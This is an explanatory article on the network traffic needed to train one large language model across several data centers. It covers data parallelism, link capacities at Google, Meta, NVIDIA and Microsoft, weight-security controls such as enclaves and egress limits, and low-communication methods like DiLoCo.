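# Training One AI Model Across Several Data Centers: Synchronization Traffic and the Security of Model Weights

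## What do the sites of a shared training run send each other?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and anyone who has the weights and the model's code can run the model. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of specialized chips, which they prefer to keep in one place. The main reason to spread them out is electricity. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, looked for spare capacity at US gas-fired power plants. The best location had about 0.8 gigawatts, while training clusters were on course to need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. One way around the shortage is to build several data centers near different power plants and train a single model across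 all of them at once.

The sites of a shared training run must all hold the same weights, even though training changes the weights every few seconds. To keep them the same, the sites send each other gradients, weight changes or the weights themselves, and this data is the run's synchronization traffic.

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), fills 2 terabytes (TB). Suppose that two sites train this model together and that each training step takes 10 seconds.

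### A training step

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, divides a training step into four phases. In the forward pass, the model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at every position. Comparing the predictions with the real text gives the loss, a single number for how wrong they were. The backward pass works from the loss back through the model's layers and computes, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. These numbers make up the gradient, which indicates the direction and size of the change to make to each weight. Memory limits how much text the chips can process at a time, so they repeat both passes on several portions and add up the gradients. The text processed between two weight updates is called the batch, and is typically one to ten million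 tokens. An algorithm called the optimizer changes the weights only in the last phase.

In its simplest form the update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, g_t$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient, and $\eta$ for a small number that sets how far each step goes. Most optimizers do more than this. Adam, a standard choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, and scales the next change accordingly. Such records are the optimizer state. With the weights, the gradients and the intermediate results of both passes, they bring the memory needed for training to between four and ten times the size of the weights, as Avesani and colleagues estimate. That is 8 to 20 TB for the trillion-weight model, so even a single copy has to spread over many chips.

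The size of the gradient depends on the size of the model, not on the amount of text. A site that processes twice as many tokens in a step still produces a gradient of one trillion numbers, or 2 TB at 16 bits each. The gradient of a batch is the average of the gradients of its parts, so different machines can compute those gradients separately.

### Two copies, one update

Data parallelism relies on that averaging. Each site holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. With sites A and B, one step runs as follows:

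1. Both sites start with identical weights and identical optimizer state. The training software splits the batch between them in proportion to their computing power, $n_A$ tokens to A and $n_B$ to B.
2. Each site runs the forward and backward passes on its own share and arrives at a local gradient, $g_A$ or $g_B$.
3. The sites combine the two into the gradient of the full batch, $g = (n_A g_A + n_B g_B)/(n_A + n_B)$. The operation that does this is an all-reduce: it sums numbers held by several machines and gives every machine the result.
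4. Each site's optimizer applies $g$ to its own copy. The starting point and the gradient are the same at both sites, so the new weights are too.

The sites don't need to send each other the optimizer state, because both rebuild it from the same gradients. They don't need to send the results of individual chips either. Each site can first add up its own chips' gradients and then send one gradient for the whole site, whether it has a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. Inside a site, engineers usually split the model further, sometimes within single layers. Splitting a layer requires several exchanges per layer, only milliseconds apart, so those exchanges stay among chips with very fast connections.

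According to Epoch AI, Google used data parallelism to train Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. NVIDIA has tested a similar scheme with a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 km apart.

The sites have to send data in both directions. If A sends its gradient to B but gets nothing back, B can compute the full average, but A can update only from its own half of the batch. After one step the sites hold different weights, and from then on A's gradients are computed for a model that B no longer has. One site could make all the updates, with B sending its gradient to A and A averaging the two and returning the new weights. But this still moves 2 TB each way, and A now has to send the weights themselves over the network.

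In plain data parallelism, the next forward pass requires the new weights, and computing those weights requires both gradients, so a late gradient delays every site.

### How much data crosses

In the crudest all-reduce, each of $D$ sites sends its whole gradient, of size $M$, to every other site, so each site sends $(D-1)M$ in total. This is acceptable with two sites, where each sends $M$, but with ten, each sends $9M$.

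A ring does better. The sites form a circle and cut their gradients into $D$ equal chunks. In each round every site passes one chunk to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers for that chunk and passes the sum on in the next round. After $D-1$ rounds each site holds one chunk that is complete, summed over all sites. The finished chunks then travel round the circle for another $D-1$ rounds until everyone has all of them. Every round moves $M/D$ out of each site, so the total that one site sends is

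$$2\,\frac{D-1}{D}\,M$$

and it receives the same amount. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) works through the case of three chips: after the first two rounds each chip has the complete sum of a different third of the gradient, and two more rounds complete the set. The same study notes that NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, uses the ring by default for data-parallel training. According to the survey *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020), Patarasuk and colleagues proved in 2009 that the ring is optimal in its use of bandwidth. Rearranging the transfers therefore won't shrink the traffic much. To send less, the sites have to exchange fewer numbers, coarser numbers, or the same numbers less often.

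The formula gives $M$ for two sites and about $1.33M$ for three, and it approaches $2M$ as the number of sites grows. This can be checked against timings from a small test by Avesani and colleagues, who trained a GPT-2-sized model on up to seven machines with 10-gigabit links. The all-reduce took 170 milliseconds with two machines, 250 with four and 340 with seven. If the software used a ring, the volume per machine should have grown 1.5-fold from two machines to four, and the time grew 1.47-fold. From two to seven, the volume should have grown 1.7-fold, but the time doubled. Delays unrelated to volume, such as waiting for the slowest machine, probably account for the difference. The hardware is tiny by current standards, so only the ratios are relevant here.

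For the trillion-weight model at two sites, each site sends 1 TB in the first half of the all-reduce and 1 TB in the second. Each site therefore sends 2 TB and receives 2 TB every 10 seconds. Two terabytes are 16 terabits, so the average rate is **1.6 terabits per second in each direction**. Over a day of 8,640 steps, the traffic adds up to about 17,000 TB each way.

This average is the minimum capacity the link needs. Training traffic comes in bursts, because the chips compute for a while with little to send and then send large blocks of numbers at once. The peak rate depends on how long the developer is willing to let chips wait. Epoch AI considered a much larger model, with 72 trillion parameters, 16-bit gradients and steps of about 5 seconds, trained across 23 sites. Spread over the whole step, one model-sized transfer would need roughly 230 terabits per second. But the design lets synchronization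 lengthen the run by at most 5%, which leaves a quarter of a second per step, and it uses links of 6,000 terabits per second in each direction between neighboring sites. The same 5% rule would give the trillion-weight model half a second per step and require a link of about 32 terabits per second. In practice a developer could use a slower link, because the backward pass finishes the last layers first and their gradients can be sent while the chips are still working on the earlier ones.

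Using 32-bit gradients would double the figure. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, but the sites still need to synchronize nearly all the weights. A batch contains millions of tokens, and different tokens use different experts, so nearly every weight gets a gradient. Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model uses 4 trillion parameters per token, but its sites exchange gradients for all 72 trillion.

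An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for sites to exchange updates at every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the time needed for a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, at a consumer upload speed of 60 megabits per second. A single update would take about 8 days and the full run about 5,000 years. People do train smaller models over the internet, but they use methods such as DiLoCo, in which sites train alone for many steps before exchanging an update.

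### If the sites split the model instead

Instead of using data parallelism, a developer could split the model by layers, with the first half at site A and the second half at site B. Neither site then holds a full copy, and the sites don't have to exchange gradients for the whole model. Site A runs the text through its layers and sends B the activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. Site B finishes the forward pass, starts the backward pass and returns the gradients of those activations, which A needs to continue the backward pass through its own layers. This exchange is also two-way, with equal volumes in each direction.

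When the model is split by layers, the volume of traffic depends on the number of tokens in the batch, not the number of weights. It equals the number of tokens times the width of the model (how many numbers represent one token) times the bytes per number. With 16-bit activations and a width of 16,384, the top of the range that Avesani and colleagues give, a batch of one million tokens comes to about 33 gigabytes each way per step, and a batch of ten million to about 330. Both are well below 2 TB, so splitting by layers may save a lot of traffic. But DeepSeek-V3's developers used up to 63 million tokens per batch, according to Epoch AI, and at that size the boundary would carry about 2 TB each way, which would save nothing.

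Sharding is a third arrangement. It keeps the data-parallel division of the text, but each machine permanently stores only a slice of the weights, gradients and optimizer state, and fetches the other slices when it needs them. The best-known versions are ZeRO-3 and fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which engineers use to save memory inside a data center. If two sites sharded a model between them, each would send its half of the weights before the forward pass, send it again before the backward pass, and then send the gradients that belong to the other site's half. That makes 3 TB each way per step, compared with 2 TB for plain data parallelism, in line with the factor of 1.5 that Avesani and colleagues report for ZeRO-3. Of those 3 TB, 2 are weights, so anyone able to read both directions of the link would have the complete model within one step. ZeRO-1 and ZeRO-2, which shard less,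 keep the total at about the data-parallel level, but half of the traffic is still weights, since each site updates its own slice and then sends out the result. A site with room for a full copy of the model has little reason to shard it with another site, so plain data parallelism is the more natural choice between distant data centers.

### Enclaves, egress limits and data diodes

Companies worried about weight theft want as little as possible to leave the network that holds the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious public plan. It is a first draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from leading AI companies. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from the US research organization RAND for security meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

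The plan centers on the **weight enclave**, an isolated network that holds the protected weights and every system that needs direct access to them, including the chips that train the model. Only signed and approved code runs there. Researchers and less sensitive systems work outside the enclave and reach the model through narrow, controlled interfaces. Each enclave occupies a single physical facility.

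An **egress limit** caps the amount of data that may leave a protected network in a given time. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company's account of its stricter security measures for more capable models, describes controls that "restrict the flow of data out of secure computing environments" where weights reside. Because a model's answers are short pieces of text and its weights run to terabytes, a limit can let the answers through and still make stealing the weights impractically slow. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap enforced in hardware, so that it would hold even if an intruder had taken over the software undetected.

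A **data diode** is stricter. The *Data Diode* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as a device that "allows data to travel only in one direction". Most network programs expect replies, so these products often pair the hardware with software that imitates them. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry describes hardware that is "physically unable" to send anything back. A diode that points into an enclave lets data in and nothing out, so that connection effectively has an egress limit of zero.

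All of this assumes that the protected model is much larger than whatever needs to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and write that where it fails, "alternative controls are required". It fails at every step of data-parallel training, because the trillion-weight model takes up 2 TB and each site has to send 2 TB every 10 seconds to keep the run going. A link that fast could also be used to copy out the entire model in the time of one step, and a diode on it would block the gradient traveling in one direction. The draft standard therefore forbids direct network connections between enclaves and requires any transfer above the cap to go by encrypted physical media. It acknowledges that training across distant sites "may prove infeasible under this constraint".

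## How are training sites linked today, and how much do the links carry?

The main reason to spread a training run over several sites is the difficulty of getting enough electricity at one, and much of that difficulty is the wait. In the US, a request to connect a load of more than 200 megawatts to the grid takes over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. Utilities also hesitate to build transmission lines for one very large customer that might go bankrupt or need less power than it expected, and even the highest-capacity corridors of the US grid carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts. Several medium-sized loads in different grid regions are easier to connect. Land and building permits cause similar problems. Fiber is cheap by comparison. Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks*, explain that electrical power is far harder to move than data, so Google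 builds where it can get power and pools the computing over its network.

More sites and longer links mean more equipment that can break during a run, which Epoch AI counts as a disadvantage of spreading training out. But under plain data parallelism, every site has its own copy of the model, so in principle the others can carry on when one drops out.

A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so it crosses a 5 km campus in 25 microseconds, a 100 km region in half a millisecond, and 1,000 km in 5 milliseconds. Network engineers quote bandwidth for one direction, so a port that sends and receives 100 gigabits per second at the same time counts as a 100-gigabit port (*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, 2026). By that convention, a 1.6-terabit link would have just enough capacity to carry the trillion-weight model's average traffic in both directions.

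### Between buildings on a campus

Google has trained Gemini models in more than one data center since the first generation. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on that generation, the largest model was trained on big groups of chips called SuperPods, some of them in different data centers. Google split the model across the chips within each SuperPod and used data parallelism between SuperPods. In *Training Gemini*, an article in the data center trade publication DCD, Google Cloud chief executive Thomas Kurian confirmed that the run used multiple sites with multiple clusters at each, but declined to say how many.

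For Gemini 2.5, Google again trained across several data centers, using pods of 8,960 chips and synchronous data parallelism rather than the low-communication methods its researchers have also developed. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that failures interrupted the run several times an hour. When chips failed, the software dropped the affected "slice" and continued at about 97% of full speed. This switch took tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, and Google attributes the rest to failures and recovery, which suggests that the links between data centers delayed the run very little.

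Google gives no distances or bandwidths for this run. Epoch AI estimated the run's total computation, concluded that Google needed between 2 and 20 pods, and guessed that these stood in two to four neighboring buildings, perhaps in New Albany, Ohio.

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) in one building, and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several. In the cross-building runs, 99% of messages between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 inside a building, so the buildings were probably no more than about ten kilometers apart. Meta gives the bandwidth between buildings only as an oversubscription ratio of between 1:3 and 1:8. At 1:8, the machines on one side could together send eight times as much data as the link can carry. The links were sufficient because only 11.3% of traffic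 crossed between buildings.

Meta sharded the model across the buildings for these runs, so both weights and gradients crossed the links at every step. The extra traffic was evidently manageable over a few kilometers.

Meta's newest cluster, Prometheus, is also in New Albany. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings, on the way to about a million. Epoch AI estimates the computing equipment's current power at 471 megawatts, mostly from satellite images. Meta used the first phase to train its Muse models, including Muse Wonder, which it released in October 2026. Pretraining made useful progress more than 85% of the time, with about one interruption every 47,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes.

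*Building the Backbone of AI* (@Scale, 2026), by Meta's engineers, describes the links at Prometheus as a concrete-encased trench up to 20 feet deep, with thirty-six conduits and more than 200,000 fibers on each path, all within a radius of 5 to 10 km. Meta itself commissioned the conduits and fiber, but they connect a mixture of its own buildings, leased space, another company's cloud capacity, and tents. The article gives no bandwidth, but if Meta used every fiber on a path, with a single 800-gigabit channel on each pair, the path would carry about 80,000 terabits per second, or 50,000 times the average need of the trillion-weight model.

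### Between sites in a region

A company can rent the link it needs to join data centers tens of kilometers apart. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that the cloud company WhiteFiber has joined two data centers 83 km apart, both owned by the operator QTS, into a system that its customers see as one cluster. The link is 12 strands of dark fiber from the network company Zayo, meaning fiber that the customer leases unlit and fits with its own equipment. It has a capacity of 136 terabits per second and a round-trip time of 0.9 milliseconds, according to vendor figures. The round-trip time is plausible, since light in fiber needs 0.83 milliseconds to cover the distance both ways. The capacity would be 85 times the average traffic of the trillion-weight model, enough to move the model's whole 2 TB in 0.12 seconds. DriveNets' *Scale-across AI*,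 a case study by the supplier of the network equipment, covers the same link. WhiteFiber sells the cluster to enterprise customers, but its launch is not evidence that anyone has trained a large model over the link.

Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a "backend aggregation" layer, a set of large switches that joins the training networks of different buildings and regions. Its capacity reaches 16,000 to 48,000 terabits per second for each pair of regions, on links that Meta encrypts. Even at the lower figure, 2 TB would cross in one millisecond. Meta reports these capacities without giving a distance or naming a training run. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, mention regional backbones for even longer distances, and Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* quotes a Meta executive on plans for clusters over regions hundreds of kilometers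 apart. According to Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025), the company already separates different kinds of long-distance traffic, using one backbone to connect its data centers to each other and another to connect them to the points where its network meets the internet.

Li and colleagues built a testbed at Meta to find out how greater distances between sites would affect training. It uses spools of fiber up to 500 km long to simulate the distance between separate clusters of NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They simulated scarce bandwidth by switching off up to 44 of the 48 links between two clusters.

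Most transfer times rose linearly with distance, except for a 2-gigabyte all-reduce among 16 GPUs, which needed manual tuning beyond 100 km. Distance slowed large messages less than small ones, because a sender that waits for each message to arrive can't send faster than the message size divided by the latency. Network cards may also limit speed. A card that spreads the packets of one transfer over many paths has to track every packet still in transit, and NVIDIA's ConnectX-6 can track 512 per connection, or about 2 megabytes. At a latency of one millisecond, this limits each connection to 16 gigabits per second, however fast the fiber is. Opening more connections raises the total speed.

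The researchers compared data parallelism between sites with splitting the model by layers, at an oversubscription of 1:16, and found that the faster method depended on the model. Data parallelism was 28% faster for a 17-billion-parameter model without experts, which was tested on a smaller research cluster. Splitting by layers was 49% faster for a 40-billion-parameter mixture of experts with 128 experts per layer. This fits what each method sends between sites, since extra experts enlarge the gradients sent in data parallelism but not the activations sent when the model is split by layers.

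Li and colleagues simulated training at the scale of 100,000 GPUs. For a model without experts, with sharded data parallelism between buildings and no packet loss, raising the latency from 50 microseconds to one millisecond (roughly 200 km of fiber) lengthened each step by only 7%. With 0.02% of packets lost, the same change lengthened it by 30%, or by 93% if the sites split the model by layers. Each lost packet adds at least one round trip, which takes longer on a longer link. In Meta's own data centers, the loss rate between regions is more than 20 times the rate within buildings. On this evidence, packet loss limits long links at least as much as the speed of light does.

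Li and colleagues considered only methods that leave the result of training unchanged, so that the people training the models don't have to wonder whether the network caused a problem. This rules out most ways of exchanging fewer or less precise numbers, which leaves finding better ways to arrange the exchange.

### Synchronizing within each site first

Suppose each of the two sites trains 50 copies of the trillion-weight model, with each copy spread over many chips. In a single ring through all 100 copies, each copy passes almost 4 TB to its neighbor per step. If neighbors in the ring alternated between the sites, 50 of these transfers would run from A to B and 50 from B to A, or about 200 TB each way. If the ring crossed only once in each direction, the sites would exchange almost 4 TB each way.

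Hierarchical synchronization halves that again. NVIDIA, which offers it in its training software, divides it into three stages:

1. Within each site, the 50 copies add up their gradients so that each copy ends with the site's total for one fiftieth of the weights. That piece is 40 GB.
2. Each copy exchanges its piece with the copy at the other site that holds the same fiftieth, and the two add their numbers together.
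3. Within each site, the copies pass the finished pieces around until every copy has the complete gradient.

Only the second stage uses the long link. Fifty exchanges of 40 GB add up to 2 TB in each direction, which is the least an ordinary all-reduce between two sites can send. The average of 1.6 terabits per second for the trillion-weight model assumes this arrangement.

It also keeps the long delay out of the first and third stages. In one of Meta's simulations, groups of 1,024 GPUs synchronized in a ring that ran between buildings. Each GPU sent only a small piece at a time, and as latency rose, waiting came to take up most of the synchronization time.

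In the hierarchical version that Li and colleagues tested, each group of machines has to hold more of the model than it would under full sharding, which leaves less memory for the text being processed. The method was slightly slower than sharding across the whole system at moderate bandwidth, but 7% faster at a bandwidth ratio of 1:16. Machines fetch weights only from others in the same building, so only gradients travel between buildings.

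### Across a continent

NVIDIA tested the method by training Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, across two Oracle data centers about 1,000 km apart, in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. Each site had 1,536 GPUs. NVIDIA reports that training ran at over 96% of the speed of 3,072 GPUs in one data center. The chips' useful work fell from 51% of their theoretical maximum at one site to 49% across two. A round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, about double the time light needs to travel through 1,000 km of fiber and back, probably because the cable's route is longer than the distance on the map. To hide the delay, the software cut the gradient into chunks and sent them while the chips were still computing.

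These figures come from NVIDIA, which sells both the chips and the software and does not give the link's bandwidth. With 16-bit gradients, each site would have sent 680 GB per step. At 10 seconds per step, that is an average of about 0.54 terabits per second, a third of the requirement for the trillion-weight model. The test also used about a thirtieth as many GPUs as Llama 4. Fewer chips take longer to process a given batch, which leaves more time to send the gradient, so the test was easier than a frontier run in this respect. It does show that a delay of 21 milliseconds is not an obstacle in itself.

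Microsoft has linked sites over a similar distance. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, so a round trip over fiber takes at least 11 milliseconds. The sites are connected by Microsoft's AI WAN (wide-area network), which does not carry general cloud traffic, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Microsoft laid some of the network's fiber and had acquired the rest years earlier, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

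The size of the network is harder to determine. In *Infinite scale* (2025), Microsoft says it added 120,000 miles of fiber in a year. A fiber mile usually means a mile of a single strand, so we can't infer much from this figure about the bandwidth between any two places. Meta's Prometheus contains 2.1 million km of fiber. If both companies count strands, Meta has put about ten times as much fiber around one business park as Microsoft added across the US in that year.

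It is also unclear whether the two Fairwater sites have trained a frontier model together. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had joined them into one system, but it declared the Wisconsin data center complete only in June 2026, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (*Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине*, 2026). The announcement therefore described a link to a site that Microsoft was still building, so it is weak evidence of a full-scale joint run.

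Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure*, write that Google can join more than a million of its chips at several sites into one training cluster. Google offers this capability to customers but has not reported a training run that used it. Google also links its sites differently from Microsoft. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*, describe a new network that carries only traffic between AI chips. It provides up to 47,000 terabits per second for 134,000 chips within a single fabric. For very large runs over several sites, Google uses Jupiter, an older network that also connects the chips to storage and ordinary computers.

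The bandwidth that the trillion-weight model needs is no longer unusual on these networks. Koley and Singh note that Google sells customers private connections to its cloud in steps of 3.2 terabits per second, mainly for bringing in training data. One step is twice the example model's average synchronization traffic.

Epoch AI drew up a 10-gigawatt design to find out how far apart sites could be and still synchronize at every step. Its 23 sites, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity nearby, lie along a 4,800 km fiber network in the eastern US. Signals take about 24 milliseconds to travel that distance and sending the gradients takes another 190, so the total is within the design's limit of a quarter of a second.

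Each link carries 6,000 terabits per second and needs about 120 pairs of fiber, with 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second on every pair. Installation costs roughly $53,000 per kilometer, and the fiber and its casing cost another $6,700. With switches, the network comes to $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centers. At the same channel speed, the trillion-weight model's average traffic would occupy two of the 64 channels on a single pair. Finishing each exchange in half a second would take 32 terabits per second, or 40 of those channels.

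The design rests on several assumptions:

- The run consists purely of pretraining, lasts 100 days and uses 30% of the chips' theoretical speed. Epoch AI chose pretraining as the hardest case, because other kinds of training are easier to divide among sites.
- Each batch contains 1.1 billion tokens, an extrapolation from research on smaller runs and about 17 times the largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3. With batches half that size, the steps would be half as long and the links would have to be more than twice as fast.
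- The sites compute and synchronize in turn, with no overlap. This is pessimistic, since developers routinely overlap the two.
- Bit errors in the fiber cause about one resent packet per synchronization. Meta's experience with packet loss between regions makes this look optimistic, although a dedicated link should lose less than a shared network.

The price excludes permits for digging across state lines, which Epoch AI expects to be complicated. Epoch AI also expects developers to prefer a single site for clusters of up to about a gigawatt and to use distant sites mainly for clusters above 10 gigawatts. The bandwidth it called "mind-boggling" already looks less extraordinary, because Meta describes at least 16,000 terabits per second between two regions.

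### Capacities without runs, runs without capacities

Public sources give the bandwidth of some links and identify training runs that used others, but they don't give both for any one link. A dash in the table marks a value that isn't publicly known.

| Link | Distance | Bandwidth each way | Latency | Fiber | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | probably neighboring buildings | – | – | Google's network | Gemini 2.5 |
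| Meta, 100,000-GPU runs | probably up to 10 km | 1:3 to 1:8 oversubscribed | 85 µs (99th percentile) | – | Llama 4 |
| Meta, Prometheus | within 10 km | – | – | commissioned by Meta | Muse Wonder |
| Meta, between regions | – | 16,000–48,000 Tbps | – | – | – |
| WhiteFiber | 83 km | 136 Tbps (vendor) | 0.9 ms round trip (vendor) | leased from Zayo | – |
| NVIDIA test | about 1,000 km | – | 21 ms round trip (vendor) | – | Nemotron-4 340B |
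| Microsoft, Fairwater | about 1,100 km | – | at least 11 ms round trip | dedicated, partly new | – |

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the table because neither appears to have published how far apart the sites of a training run were, how fast the links between them were, or how the sites synchronized. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's AI network supports OpenAI's workloads, but these could include serving users or moving data as well as training. Developers that publish such details give the capacity of a link but not how much data a run sent over it. The closest figure to a measurement is Meta's 11.3%, which is a share of an unpublished total.

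## How do low-communication methods cut the traffic, and what do they cost?

The trillion-weight model needs 1.6 terabits per second because its two sites exchange a full gradient at every step, at 16 bits per value. The traffic falls if the sites synchronize less often or use fewer bits per value. Either change produces a different model from the one ordinary data parallelism would have produced, so the developer has to check that it is as good. Much of the published work on such methods comes from Google, under the name DiLoCo (distributed low-communication).

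### DiLoCo

In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then combine their copies into one new set of weights and start again from there. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the idea from federated learning, which trains a shared model on many devices that keep their data to themselves. With $k$ sites, one round runs as follows:

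1. Every site starts from the same weights, $\theta^{(t-1)}$.
2. Site $i$ trains alone for $H$ steps on its own share of the data, using AdamW (a variant of Adam), and ends with weights $\theta_i^{(t)}$.
3. The site subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference is its outer gradient, $\Delta_i^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}$.
4. The sites average their outer gradients with an all-reduce, $\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \Delta_i^{(t)}$.
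5. An outer optimizer applies the average to the old shared weights, and every site continues from the result.

If the outer optimizer simply subtracted $\Delta^{(t)}$ from the old weights, the result would be the average of the sites' new weights. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which also takes earlier rounds into account. In its usual form,

$$m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + \Delta^{(t)}, \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \eta\,\bigl(\Delta^{(t)} + \mu\, m_t\bigr)$$

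where $m_t$ is a running total in which older outer gradients gradually fade. Douillard, Feng and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.9 and $\eta$, the outer learning rate, to 0.7. In the first round, with no history to draw on, the shared weights then move 1.33 times as far as plain averaging would take them. Plain averaging and Adam both did worse as outer optimizers.

Each site keeps its own Adam records from round to round and never sends them to the others. The sites don't exchange the outer momentum either, because each can compute it from the same averages.

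An outer gradient has one value per weight, so each exchange is as large as in data parallelism. Low-communication methods reduce traffic because the sites exchange outer gradients only once every $H$ steps, where $H$ is the synchronization interval. With $H = 500$, the two sites training the trillion-weight model would each send 2 TB every 83 minutes, an average of 3.2 gigabits per second.

The first tests of DiLoCo used models of 60 to 400 million weights. In the main test, Douillard, Feng and colleagues had eight workers train a 150-million-weight model with $H = 500$, starting from a version that had already gone through 24,000 ordinary steps. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same number of steps and amount of data, but communicated 500 times as often. A single worker that made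 eight times as many updates, each on a smaller batch, reached 14.72 but would have taken eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore gets less out of its data and computation than a slower run could.

Lengthening the interval $H$ from 50 to 1,000 cut the traffic by a factor of 20 and raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Perplexity rose by only 2.1% when each worker's outer gradient had a 50% chance of being lost in each exchange.

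### Total traffic and peak traffic

DiLoCo cuts total traffic much more than it cuts the link speed a developer needs, because the chips wait while the whole update crosses the link. For the trillion-weight model with $H = 24$ and 16-bit values, each site sends 2 TB every 240 seconds, an average of 67 gigabits per second. But if synchronization may lengthen the run by at most 5%, those 2 TB have to cross in 12 seconds, which requires a link of 1.3 terabits per second.

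Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the bandwidth needed to train a 671-billion-weight model with 20-second steps. To keep the chips computing half the time, data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second and DiLoCo with $H = 100$ needed 4.3, a 75-fold saving. To keep them computing 95% of the time, data parallelism needed 687 and DiLoCo needed 72, a saving of less than tenfold, even though the DiLoCo sites still exchanged updates only a hundredth as often.

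Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, addresses the peak with three changes.

The first is to divide the model into fragments and synchronize them in turn. Each fragment still trains for $H$ steps between exchanges. With $H = 100$ and two fragments, the sites exchange the first at steps 100, 200, and the second at steps 150, 250, and so on. Total traffic stays the same, but each exchange is smaller. A 24-layer model with three layers per fragment has eight fragments, so peak traffic falls by a factor of eight.

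The second change is to keep training while a fragment is in transit. A site sends its outer gradient for the fragment, trains for another $\tau$ steps, and then blends the new shared version into its own:

$$\theta_{\text{site}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{site}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{shared}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the site overwrites any training updates made to the fragment during the delay, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it averages the two versions. On a 500-million-weight model, delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues recommend a delay of at most five steps, because longer delays speed up training only slightly more.

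Overlap may be safe only when the sites exchange the model in fragments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes two runs with 1.5-billion-weight models that used a five-step overlap but exchanged the whole model at once. The loss jumped when the sites merged their updates, and training broke down after about 900 steps with $H = 100$ and after about 500 with $H = 30$.

The third change reduces total traffic by having the sites send each outer-gradient value in 4 bits. One bit holds the sign and three hold the exponent, which leaves only a few possible sizes, each double the one below. The receiving site adds the values in 32-bit precision.

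Douillard, Donchev and colleagues tested the full method on a one-billion-weight model with $H = 100$ and 250 billion tokens of text. Data parallelism exchanged 4,418 TB over the run and Streaming DiLoCo 11 TB, 400 times less. The longer interval between synchronizations accounts for a factor of 100, and the shorter values account for a factor of 4. Both models ended with a loss of 2.45. Streaming DiLoCo scored slightly higher on two question-answering tests and about two points lower on a third.

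The table applies each change to the trillion-weight model. The last column gives the slowest link that would keep the run within 5% of full speed. For the fragmented versions, that figure is the average traffic rate, because the chips keep computing during transfers.

| Method | Each site sends | Average, each way | Link needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 16 bits | 2 TB every 10 s | 1,600 Gbps | 32,000 Gbps |
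| DiLoCo, $H = 24$, 16 bits | 2 TB every 240 s | 67 Gbps | 1,300 Gbps |
| DiLoCo, $H = 500$, 16 bits | 2 TB every 83 min | 3.2 Gbps | 64 Gbps |
| 24 fragments with overlap, $H = 24$, 16 bits | 83 GB every 10 s | 67 Gbps | 67 Gbps |
| 24 fragments with overlap, $H = 24$, 4 bits | 21 GB every 10 s | 17 Gbps | 17 Gbps |

In the last row, each site sends a complete update of **0.5 TB every 240 seconds, or about 17 gigabits per second in each direction**. This is 96 times less traffic than data parallelism, and a single 100-gigabit port could easily carry it.

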